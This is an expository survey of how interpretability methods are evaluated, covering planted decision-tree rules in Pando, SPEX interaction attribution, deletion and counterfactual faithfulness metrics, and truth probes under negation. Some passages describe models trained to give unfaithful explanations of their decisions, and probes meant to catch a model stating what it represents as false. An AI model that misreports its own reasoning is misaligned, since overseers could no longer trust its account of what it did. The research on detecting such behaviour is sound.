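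Even a network that has learned the grammar may implement it in an unexpected way. The textbook method for nested brackets keeps a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing it when the matching closing bracket appears. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows that two-layer transformers can solve the task with attention patterns that do not resemble a stack, and that trained ones typically solve it this way. We can therefore use a grammar as a reference for which symbols must interact, but not for which circuit the network uses.

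Jumelet and Zuidema then tried their methods on RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. They used the links between words in an automatic grammatical parse as a stand-in reference. Scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.76. The zero vector, which had been a poor replacement on the brackets, was now among the best. In the one configuration they checked, scores also fell with sentence length (a correlation of −0.38), even though no sentence exceeded 14 words. They expected this because a longer sentence gives each word more potential partners. But the score is a relative rank, so the chance score stays near 0.5 at any length and can't by itself explain the decline. Either the methods became less accurate or RoBERTa relied less on the parsed links, and we can't determine which from the parse. Jumelet and Zuidema use the term "Attribution Generalisation problem"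 for the difficulty of carrying results over from small artificial settings to real language models.

### Planted rules

Researchers can apply the same idea to language models that read ordinary words by planting rules for the models to learn. In an early example, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) used partly synthetic data to teach text classifiers simple word-based shortcuts, so the researchers knew which words should receive high attribution scores. Some of the most popular methods did poorly even on these simple shortcuts.

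*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 to answer yes or no according to hidden decision trees. Each input describes a case, such as a car someone might buy, through ten named fields. Each tree uses one to four of these fields, for instance "yes if the brand is X and the price is below Y". *Pando* kept only models whose answers matched their tree's more than 95 percent of the time.

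They also varied what the models had learned to say about their decisions. Some models saw only inputs and answers in training. Others learned to add a faithful explanation that named the correct fields, and others an unfaithful one that confidently cited fields the rule does not use. This matters because an interpretability tool may appear useful when simply asking the model would have worked as well. Zhong and colleagues make the point precisely with a bound:

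$$0\le \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}.$$

$\mathrm{Acc}^*$ is the best achievable accuracy at predicting the model's answer $Y$ to a new input $X$, given example answers $D$, the model's own explanation $V$ and, optionally, the tool's output $W$. $I$ measures the information that $W$ adds about $Y$. If $W$ adds none, the tool cannot improve this accuracy.

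In the experiment, a language model received ten inputs with the fine-tuned model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool on those inputs. It proposed a rule, and a second language model used the rule to predict the answers to 90 further inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Additional information | No explanation trained | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
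|---|---|---|---|
| None (black-box baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Only gradients and relevance patching, a refinement of gradient attribution, consistently beat the baseline. Asking the model to explain itself was the best method when its explanation was faithful. The logit lens, which reads intermediate activations as if they were the model's final ones, made no reliable difference, and neither did learned features or circuit tracing. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56 percent of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but at most 2.3 percent of the variation in the logit lens and feature-based scores that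 Zhong and colleagues analysed.

The gains are modest, though. A program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples, without access to the model's internals, scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 percent in the three conditions. It had the advantage of searching only for trees, which was the correct form of the rule, but with unfaithful explanations it scored almost as well as the best tool.

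Relevance patching becomes more or less useful as rules become more complex, depending on the score. Among models without trained explanations, its lead over the baseline in predictive accuracy fell from 6.5 points for two-field rules to 3.6 for four-field rules. Its lead at naming the correct fields (measured by F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly named fields) grew from 6.1 points with one field to 22.7 with four. The tool still identified relevant fields, but ten examples were too few to recover the full rule.

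Pando therefore provides a good reference for which fields matter, but not for the internal computation. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the models contain explicit decision trees. Pando's depth grades also need the shortcut check described earlier, because the answers at the ends of the branches are random apart from an overall balance. A split may lead to the same answer on both sides, and the field it tests may then have no effect.

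### Human labels and published explanations

None of these references applies to an ordinary model reading ordinary text, so testers usually use human judgement instead. In HotpotQA, for example, people marked the sentences that support each answer. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank has human sentiment ratings for every phrase in the parse trees of 11,855 sentences from film reviews. A tester can therefore compare a method's account of "not good" with the ratings for "good" and for the whole phrase.

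Such labels record how people read the text, but a model may reach the right answer in a different way. Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*, examined how sentiment classifiers of the time handled sentences with a negation. The negation did not apply to the words that carried the sentiment in 80 percent of the sentences the classifiers got right, but in only 25 percent of those they got wrong. This suggests that the classifiers had learned to ignore most negations. An explanation that correctly showed this would score worse against human ratings than one that wrongly gave "not" a role in the prediction.

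The labels can also be wrong. Barnes and colleagues collected 1,113 test sentences that all four of their classifiers misclassified, and judged 277 of the original labels to be incorrect. The error rate across whole datasets is presumably much lower, but a test that focuses on difficult sentences will include a higher proportion of these errors.

Researchers' published accounts of circuits at least describe the model. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems could reproduce these accounts. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of circuits from six published analyses. The agent ran experiments and described each component's role, and another model judged whether its descriptions matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but closer inspection showed that the comparison was a weak test.

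Some of the published descriptions were doubtful. An earlier analysis of the name task in Pythia-160M had labelled one attention head a "previous-token head". On 150 examples of general text, that head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. The label may still be right for the template, but a benchmark that uses it as the correct answer would penalise a more accurate description of the head's behaviour on other text.

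Agreement with a published explanation also does not show that a system discovered it. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the name circuit in GPT-2, it listed the heads by layer and number. This memorisation was easy to miss because Claude had not mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and its descriptions were imperfect. In another task, it guessed an algorithm close to the published one without running experiments. Accuracy on the name task fell sharply once random noise made up more than 70 percent of the experimental results, so memory was not the whole explanation. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and could not run its own experiments scored about as well as the agent, so better research did not earn a higher score.

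Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published answer. If two heads have the same role, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 for coherence, against −0.28 to −0.18 for random groupings. The check tests whether the heads in a group behave alike, but a coherent group can still have the wrong description.

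### Realism, certainty and complexity

| Reference | Realism | Certainty | Complexity reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled program | Low; mostly zero weights | Complete | Sorting, nested brackets |
| Trained-in circuit | Fairly low; tiny models with one task each | High, but only on inputs like those in training | Short algorithmic tasks, simplified name task |
| Artificial grammar | Low; small networks and no real words | High for which symbols interact, if no shortcut works | 20 symbols, four levels of nesting |
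| Planted rule | Moderate; a language model with narrow extra training | High for which fields matter | Four relevant fields out of ten |
| Human labels | High; natural text | Low; they describe the reader | Any text that people can label |
| Published explanation | High; ordinary pretrained models | Uncertain and often incomplete | Mostly short templates |

No option provides a highly certain explanation for long, natural inputs. A partial reference, such as counterfactual inputs that distinguish between rival algorithms, is enough for many purposes. The most practical way to test a method on a known rule in a real language model is to plant the rule in the model, but a planted mechanism may be easier to find than one the model learned in ordinary training.

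*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned to have a particular belief or behaviour. It compared each model's activations on the first five tokens of unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning. Adding the average difference to the model's activations made it produce text resembling its fine-tuning data. An AI investigator with access to these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as investigators that could only question the model. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces.

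That remedy proved unreliable in later work. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then looked for the quirks with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

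Two other changes had clearer effects. Quirks were often harder to find when Szablewski and colleagues mixed them into a model's original post-training data instead of adding them afterwards. They were also harder to find in models that learned them by imitating another model's outputs. The oracles identified the quirk in these models 16.3 percent of the time, compared with 41.1 percent in directly trained models. The models had only about a billion parameters, and the quirks differed in topic rather than logical structure, so the gap may be a different size for rules with several conditions.

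If planted rules are generally easier to find, a method's failure to find them is more informative than its success. But planting can also disadvantage a particular method, as the small gradients in InterpBench suggest. In Pando, the learned features came from dictionaries made for the original Gemma model, and those dictionaries may have no feature for a rule that fine-tuning added. Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend testing each method on models that were trained in several ways and show the planted behaviour equally often.

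## Testing word-importance scores when words interact

Attribution methods were the most useful internal tools on Pando's planted rules, where the main task was to find the fields that mattered. Showing how words combine is harder for these methods because most treat the output as a sum of one score per word. In a phrase such as "never fails", the combined effect is not the sum of the words' separate effects.

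### Additive scores and "never fails"

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as their running example. To see what each word contributes, a researcher can mask some of the words and run the model again. Let $m_i$ be 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is masked, and let $f(m)$ be the resulting score, such as the logit for positive sentiment. An additive method looks for numbers $\phi_i$ such that

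$$f(m)\approx\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i m_i.$$

Two additive methods are especially common. LIME masks random sets of words and fits a sparse linear model to the results, with more weight on texts that stay close to the original. Shapley values come from game theory. The Shapley value of a word is the average change in score when that word joins the words already present, over every order in which one could add the $n$ words:

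$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all words and $f(S)$ is the score when only the words in $S$ are present.

Now take an idealised model in which only "never" and "fails" affect the score:

| "never" | "fails" | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | +1 |
| present | masked | −1 |
| masked | present | −1 |
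| masked | masked | +1 |

The words can be added in two orders. Adding "never" first changes the score from +1 to −1, a difference of −2. Adding it after "fails" changes the score from −1 to +1, a difference of +2. The average is 0, and by symmetry "fails" also gets 0.

No other additive scores predict the four rows better. The average score is 0 whether "never" is present or masked, and the same is true of "fails", so the best additive fit predicts 0 for every row. Its R², the share of the variation in the score that it explains, is 0. A single term for the pair, equal to +1 when both words are present or both are masked and −1 otherwise, gives an R² of 1.

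The choice of pair term matters. The product $m_1m_2$ matches how many people think of an interaction, as an effect that appears only when both words are present. With a constant, this term reaches an R² of only one third here. Fitting the table exactly with products also requires the two single-word terms, giving $f=1-2m_1-2m_2+4m_1m_2$.

The Shapley values are calculated correctly. They have to add up to the difference between the scores for the full text and the fully masked text, which is 0. Other additive methods give different numbers for the same table. Removing one word at a time from the full sentence gives +2 for each word, and LIME's scores also tend to be positive because it puts less weight on the fully masked text. Kang and colleagues report positive scores for both words from additive methods on their real sentence. A reader could easily conclude that "fails" is a positive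 word for the model, although in the table it makes the score negative whenever "never" is masked.

In a real model, "fails" would probably have some negative effect of its own, and an additive fit would explain part of the variation. The amount left unexplained has to be measured.

### Scoring phrases instead of words

Researchers noticed this problem before transformers became standard, when many text classifiers were LSTMs, networks that read one word at a time and update a running state. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition, which scores a whole phrase inside an LSTM. It splits every internal state into two parts, $h_t=\beta_t+\gamma_t$, where $\beta_t$ comes from the phrase alone and $\gamma_t$ involves at least one other word. LSTMs repeatedly multiply internal quantities, so the method expands each product and assigns terms that come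 only from the phrase to $\beta$ and terms that involve other words to $\gamma$. The phrase's score is the contribution of the last $\beta$ to the output. Subtracting the scores of "not" and "good" from the score of "not good" measures the effect of the negation.

Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and business reviews from Yelp. Their first test used short phrases that contain a word or phrase of the opposite sentiment, such as "used to be my favorite". Four older methods gave the positive and negative subphrases nearly the same distribution of scores, while contextual decomposition separated them. Their second test used film reviews in which a phrase covering between one and two thirds of the text had the opposite human label from the whole review. On a scale from 0 (no separation between positive and negative phrases)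 to 1 (complete separation), contextual decomposition scored 0.74, plain gradients 0.61, removing the phrase 0.58, and integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a blank input and the real one, 0.33. Contextual decomposition also separated negations that make a phrase positive ("isn't a bad film") from those that make it negative ("isn't very interesting").

These checks assume that "favorite" should get a positive score inside "used to be my favorite". That is right if the score is supposed to describe the word by itself. A method that measures the word's effect in its context could reasonably give it a negative score, so the methods differ partly because they measure different things. For computational reasons, the researchers also only explained texts of at most 40 words, while Yelp reviews in the dataset average 160.

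Contextual decomposition scores any given phrase but does not choose which phrases to score. In *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) extended it to other kinds of network and added a search for phrases, calling the result agglomerative contextual decomposition. The search starts from the highest-scoring words and extends each group by one neighbouring word at a time, prioritizing the extensions that change the score most. For "not very good", the resulting tree first joins "very" and "good" into a strongly positive phrase, then adds "not", which makes the phrase negative.

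The evidence on opposite sentiments came mostly from examples. In one review that the LSTM wrongly judged positive, the method gave the right sign to "a great ensemble cast" and to a longer negative phrase, and showed that the error arose when the model combined the two. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) describes a further test in which 11 people saw explanations from a good model and a partly randomised one and had to pick the more accurate model. This test measures whether explanations help people compare models, but a phrase score could be wrong and still help. A later method, HEDGE, builds its hierarchy from the top down. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), HEDGE was also tested on film reviews.

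*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) identifies a flaw in both decomposition methods. The $\beta$ part is supposed to describe the phrase alone, but its formulas include $\gamma$, so the same phrase gets different scores in different sentences. The paper's alternative, sampling and occlusion, replaces the ten words around a phrase with words drawn from a language model, measures how much the model's score drops when the phrase is masked, and averages over 20 replacements. The paper also applies the sampling idea to contextual decomposition. The table shows how well each method's phrase scores correlated with human sentiment ratings on the film reviews.

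| Method | LSTM | BERT (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Masking the phrase in its original context | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients with Shapley values | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Agglomerative contextual decomposition | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Sampling and contextual decomposition | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.56 | 0.66 |

On BERT, both older decomposition methods did worse than masking the phrase, so the success of contextual decomposition on LSTMs did not carry over to the kind of model people use now. The additive method in the second row did nearly as well as the best ones, presumably because most phrases do not reverse the sentiment of their parts. Correlation over all phrases is therefore a weak test of composition, and the narrower tests that Murdoch and colleagues ran on opposing phrases are more informative.

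Jin and colleagues also found that replacing a wider stretch of context soon stopped improving the scores. They take this to support the idea that distant words rarely interact. That may be true of a 20-word film review, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking example in which the important connection is between a name in the claim and the same name in the evidence. A search that joins only neighbouring words could group the two names only by including everything between them.

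### How SPEX finds distant interactions

Exhaustive interaction indices include distant words by fitting a term for every group of up to $d$ words. For a text of $n$ words, the number of terms grows roughly as $n^d$. A text of 1,000 words has about 166 million triples and about 8 trillion groups of five. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of such methods at about 20 input parts, although in their own experiments the pairwise versions ran on texts of up to 63 words. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) can handle about 1,000 parts because it chooses masks that let it identify the important groups without listing them all.

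It starts by rewriting the model's output as a sum of terms like the pair term above:

$$f(m)=\sum_{k}(-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle}F(k).$$

Each $k$ stands for a group of words, and $\langle m,k\rangle$ is the number of words present from that group. Masking or restoring any one word in the group changes the sign of its term. The Fourier coefficient $F(k)$ is the size of the term. In the "never fails" table, the coefficient of the pair is 1 and all others are 0.

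The expansion also explains why the Shapley values missed the pair. Kang and colleagues derive that

$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{k\ni i,\ |k|\ \text{odd}}\frac{F(k)}{|k|},$$

so terms for groups of two, four or any other even number of words contribute nothing to a Shapley value.

A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ coefficients. SPEX assumes that these are sparse, meaning that only a few are large and that each large one involves few words, usually fewer than five.

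1. It draws eight random masking patterns and forms all 256 combinations of them. It runs the model on each combination and does the same for two more sets of eight patterns.
2. It applies a Fourier transform to each batch of 256 outputs. This gives 256 sums, each of which adds up all the coefficients that the batch cannot tell apart. Because few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient.
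3. It repeats each batch with certain words switched from present to masked or the reverse. If a switch affects an odd number of words in a group, the sign of that group's coefficient changes. For the pair "never fails", switching only "never" changes the sign, and switching both words does not. The pattern of sign changes over many switches identifies the group.
4. Smaller coefficients in the same sum can corrupt some of the signs. SPEX therefore takes its switches from an error-correcting code of the kind engineers use to send messages over noisy channels, and decodes the group as if it were such a message.
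5. It subtracts each coefficient it has found from the other sums. This may leave another sum with a single large coefficient, so it repeats the decoding until it finds nothing new.

The number of model runs SPEX needs grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. With the settings in the main experiments, it needs 21,504 runs for a text of 12 to 36 parts and 43,008 for one of about 1,000 to 2,000. That is far fewer than the trillions of candidate groups, but still a lot of runs to explain one output. If the model's output depends on many interactions at once, the sparsity assumption fails and the method may fail too.

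### Results on longer inputs

Kang and colleagues measure faithfulness by how well an explanation $\hat f$ predicts the model's output on masks it has not seen:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_m\big(\hat f(m)-f(m)\big)^2}{\sum_m\big(f(m)-\bar f\big)^2},$$

where $\bar f$ is the average output. They estimated it from 10,000 random masks per text.

The experiments used three datasets: film reviews, classified by sentiment; HotpotQA, whose answers draw on several Wikipedia articles; and DROP, whose questions require operations such as counting or sorting facts in a passage. A fine-tuned DistilBERT classified the reviews and Llama-3.2 3B answered the questions. For the questions, $f(m)$ measures how likely the model still is to produce its original answer. Each table cell gives the R² of SPEX, followed by the R² of the better of two additive methods, LIME and Banzhaf values, which are related to Shapley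 values. Lengths are in sentences for HotpotQA and in words for the other two datasets.

| Input parts | Sentiment | DROP | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 / 0.84 | – | 0.87 / 0.38 |
| 16–31 | 0.97 / 0.75 | – | 0.67 / 0.49 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 / 0.68 | 0.58 / 0.29 | 0.57 / 0.45 |
| 64–127 | 0.87 / 0.66 | 0.51 / 0.30 | 0.63 / 0.53 |
| 128–255 | 0.82 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.43 | – |
| 256–511 | 0.76 / 0.62 | 0.48 / 0.44 | – |
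| about 512–1,023 | 0.73 / 0.61 | 0.55 / 0.48 | – |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 / 0.59 | – | – |

SPEX did better than additive scores in every cell, so interactions account for part of the output that additive scores miss. Where exhaustive methods could run, the best of them did about as well as SPEX. On HotpotQA texts of 16 to 31 sentences, for example, the best exhaustive method scored 0.72 and SPEX scored 0.67.

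The top row is weaker evidence than it seems. A 14-word text has only 16,384 possible masks, fewer than the number of model runs SPEX uses at that length. SPEX's R² near 1 on the shortest reviews therefore mostly measures how well it reproduces outputs it was fitted to.

SPEX's lead over additive methods is small on the longest inputs. It falls from 0.25 to 0.12 on sentiment between the third row and the last, and from 0.49 to 0.10 on HotpotQA between the shortest and longest inputs. Either interactions matter less in longer texts or SPEX finds fewer of them. The number of terms it reports for sentiment also falls, from about 370 in the shortest reviews to 82 in the longest, but we would expect that under either explanation. The texts also differ from row to row, so the table cannot isolate the effect of length the way matched filler could.

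R² also has a limitation that grows with text length. A random mask keeps about half of the words, so in a 1,000-word review it almost never keeps more than 550. A high R² therefore shows that an explanation predicts the model's behaviour on half-erased texts, but it is weak evidence about how the model responds to changing two words of the full review. These masks also put Shapley values at a disadvantage, and their R² fell as low as −17 on the longest reviews. As Kang and colleagues note, Shapley values are supposed to add up to the output on the full text, not to predict the output on masked texts.

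Two other checks do not rely on R². The first used the sentences that people labelled as relevant in HotpotQA, though the model may have relied on different ones. SPEX's ten strongest interactions recovered more of these sentences than did two exhaustive indices limited to groups of three. In one 128-sentence example, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction was between the three labelled sentences.

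The second check changed the model's behaviour. In an altered trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the people, and the final sentence says pulling the lever might strain a muscle. Llama-3.2 3B answered the true-or-false question correctly only 11.8 percent of the time. SPEX gave many words in the last sentence negative scores, meaning they pushed the model towards the wrong answer, even though the sentence gives another reason for the right one. When the researchers deleted the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8 percent. This is only one prompt, but the result is easier to trust than one from scattered masks because the remaining text was still grammatical.

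### Fewer model runs with ProxySPEX

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs by about a factor of ten. They noticed that when a group of words interacts strongly, some smaller groups within it usually do too, such as pairs within a group of three. On 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they took the groups with the largest coefficients and dropped one word at a time from each. More than 80 percent of the resulting smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest.

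Decision trees learn this kind of structure well because they add one condition at a time. ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and trains boosted trees to predict its outputs, with each new tree correcting the errors of the previous ones. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15 to 25 percent higher than that of a sparse linear model. With the same limited number of runs, SPEX often did no better than the linear model. ProxySPEX reduces computing time by a smaller factor than it reduces the number of runs, about three on a small sentiment model and five on a larger image-text model.

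The shortcut works less well for some compositional inputs. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that boosted trees do worse when interactions are sparse but not nested. The idealised "never fails" table is the simplest case of this. If a tree first splits on "never", the average score is 0 on both sides, so the split appears useless and there is no basis for continuing to "fails". In a real model where "fails" also has an effect of its own, the tree could start by splitting on "fails". Someone who wants to test for pure reversals should still include a few planted ones, as Jumelet and Zuidema did with their artificial grammars, before relying on ProxySPEX to find them.

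### Deletion scores and input length

Many evaluations of attribution methods do not fit a surrogate at all. They take the highest-scoring words, called the rationale $R$, and either delete them or keep nothing else. If $p(\hat y\mid X)$ is the probability the model gives to its original prediction $\hat y$ on the full text $X$, the two usual scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=\max\big(0,\;p(\hat y\mid X)-p(\hat y\mid X\setminus R)\big),$$

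$$\text{sufficiency}=1-\max\big(0,\;p(\hat y\mid X)-p(\hat y\mid R)\big).$$

Higher is better for both. Researchers often rescale them by the result on a blank input and average over several sizes of rationale.

The "never fails" table shows how deletion can penalise a correct explanation. If an explanation names both words, deleting them leaves the score at +1, so comprehensiveness is 0. If it names only "never", deleting that word moves the score to −1, so comprehensiveness is high and the incomplete explanation ranks above the complete one. The pair gets the best possible sufficiency score, but so would an explanation that names neither word.

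Text length also complicates comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, compared the two scores on film reviews (18 words on average), news items (36), reading-comprehension passages from MultiRC (305) and medical abstracts from Evidence Inference (363). On the two short datasets, both scores rose as the rationale grew. On the medical abstracts, comprehensiveness depended much less on the size of the rationale. Zhao and Aletras suggest that deleting 2 percent of a 300-word text, or six words, may already remove everything relevant. A fixed percentage also covers more words in a longer text, since a tenth of a film review is about two words and a tenth of a medical abstract is about 36.

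They then measured how often each score ranked a real attribution method above random word scores. The table also includes their proposed "soft" replacements. These randomly blank out part of each word's vector, in proportion to the word's attribution score, instead of deleting whole words.

| Score | Film reviews | News | MultiRC | Medical abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
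| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Sufficiency | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Without ties, a coin flip would get 0.5, and both deletion scores are below that on every dataset. In one medical abstract, random words got a comprehensiveness of 0.853 and words chosen by the DeepLift method got 0.813, possibly because DeepLift chose the same few words repeatedly. The soft versions did better in six of eight comparisons and helped most on the medical abstracts, but made comprehensiveness slightly worse on MultiRC and sufficiency clearly worse on news.

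The differences between columns cannot all be attributed to length, because the datasets have different tasks and three different models produced the predictions. The comparison also assumes that real attribution methods are more faithful than random scores. If some are no better than random, a good measure should not score them higher.

### Natural counterfactuals in place of deletion

Deletion can also leave unnatural text, so a drop in the model's confidence may reflect the strange wording rather than the loss of the deleted words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often altered film reviews were unnatural. They counted a review as unnatural if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99 percent of the original reviews. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained to follow instructions,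 deleting the top-ranked words made between 20 and 81 percent of the reviews unnatural, depending on the attribution method that ranked the words. Replacing the words with a marker for masked or unknown text made at least 93 percent unnatural.

For a copy of Gemma fine-tuned on the sentiment task, the figure was below 3 percent for every method of removal. The texts were no more natural than before, but their oddness had little effect on the fine-tuned model. This suggests that the sentiment results for SPEX, which come from a fine-tuned classifier, are more reliable than its results on HotpotQA and DROP. Those came from an instruction-tuned Llama given text with a marker for unknown text inserted, a combination close to the one that caused the most trouble in Gemma.

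Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh propose rewriting the important words instead of removing them. They train a second language model, the editor, to fill in blanks so that the text gets a different label. The tester blanks out the 10 percent of words that an attribution method scores as most important, has the editor fill them in, and checks whether the original model changes its prediction. If it does not, the tester blanks out another 10 percent, up to half the text. A more faithful attribution method should need fewer changes. With three editors, between 1 and 11 percent of the rewritten film reviews were unnatural for the instruction-tuned model. The editors also produced similar rankings of the attribution methods, while the deletion-based alternatives produced inconsistent rankings for that model.

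By this test, some popular methods are barely better than chance. With the smallest editor and the fine-tuned model, a simple gradient score required changing 33.5 percent of a film review on average, compared with 44.1 percent for an estimate of Shapley values and 44.6 percent for random scores. With the instruction-tuned model, the three figures were 41.4, 43.6 and 44.8 percent. For that model, no method consistently beat random scores on news items. The low numbers that Zhao and Aletras found for deletion scores may therefore be partly due to weaknesses in the attribution methods.

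The editor may change the prediction by exploiting a shortcut in the model, in which case the test favors attribution methods that point to places where the shortcut works. Running the editor on long texts takes a lot of computation, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested it only on classification. The test still evaluates a ranking of single words, so it cannot show whether a method has identified an interaction.

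For a suspected interaction, one can write the counterfactuals by hand. "Her acting never fails to impress" and "Her acting often manages to impress" are positive, while "often fails" and "never manages" are negative. All four sentences are fluent and have the same number of words. If $f$ is the model's sentiment score, the interaction is

$$\big(f_{\text{never fails}}-f_{\text{often fails}}\big)-\big(f_{\text{never manages}}-f_{\text{often manages}}\big),$$

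which equals 4 if the positive sentences score +1 and the negative ones −1, and 0 if the words' effects simply add up. This works only once someone knows which pair to test. SPEX or ProxySPEX can propose a few candidates from masked texts, and the tester can then check those candidates on natural ones.

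## Testing probes on logical operators and long inputs

A probe gives one score to a whole text, so it does not have to divide credit for an output among words. It computes this score from the model's activations, often at the last token, where attention may already have combined information from the earlier tokens. If the model has computed how "not" changes a sentence, a probe may be able to detect the result.

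The most studied example is the truth probe, which classifies statements as true or false. Researchers hope to use truth probes to detect when a model produces statements that it internally represents as false. They mostly train the probes on simple sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", so it matters whether the probes still work when a sentence contains a logical operator or appears in the middle of a long conversation.

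### Truth probes and negation

A typical truth probe is linear. If $h$ is the activation at the last token and $\mu$ is the average activation over the training statements, the score is

$$s=w\cdot(h-\mu).$$

Training finds the vector $w$, called the truth direction, that best separates true statements from false ones. The usual grade is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half:

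$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{true}}>s_{\text{false}})+\tfrac12P(s_{\text{true}}=s_{\text{false}}).$$

A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means the probe ranks almost every false statement above almost every true one, so its scores systematically separate the two but have the wrong sign.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two early methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and concluded that they "fail to generalize in very basic ways". For example, classifiers trained on plain statements failed on negated versions of the same statements. The model was LLaMA 30b, according to a summary titled *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that the methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs.

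In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute probe failures to the models rather than the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. The choice of probe made little difference in the stronger models. Bao and colleagues conclude that simple probes are good enough and that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction.

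An account by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explains how a probe can fail in this way. They found that truth occupies two dimensions of the activations. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then roughly

$$\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P.$$

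The general direction $t_G$ separates true from false in both kinds of sentence. The polarity direction $t_P$ also separates them, but its sign flips under negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements never sees the two come apart, so it learns something close to their sum, $w=t_G+t_P$. If the two directions are roughly perpendicular or not, its score on a negated statement is

$$s=\tau\,(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=\tau\,\big(|t_G|^2-|t_P|^2\big).$$

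The probe therefore works on negations if the general direction is stronger, classifies them backwards if the polarity direction is stronger, and performs close to chance if the two are equal. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences avoids the problem. The summary of *Truth is Universal* reports 94 percent accuracy on simple statements for a classifier built this way.

The relative strength of the general truth direction and the polarity direction changes from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38 percent of the variance related to truth, and the general direction explained about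 10 percent. At layer 12, each explained about 33 percent. By the middle layers, the general direction was stronger, and the probes transferred well to negated statements.

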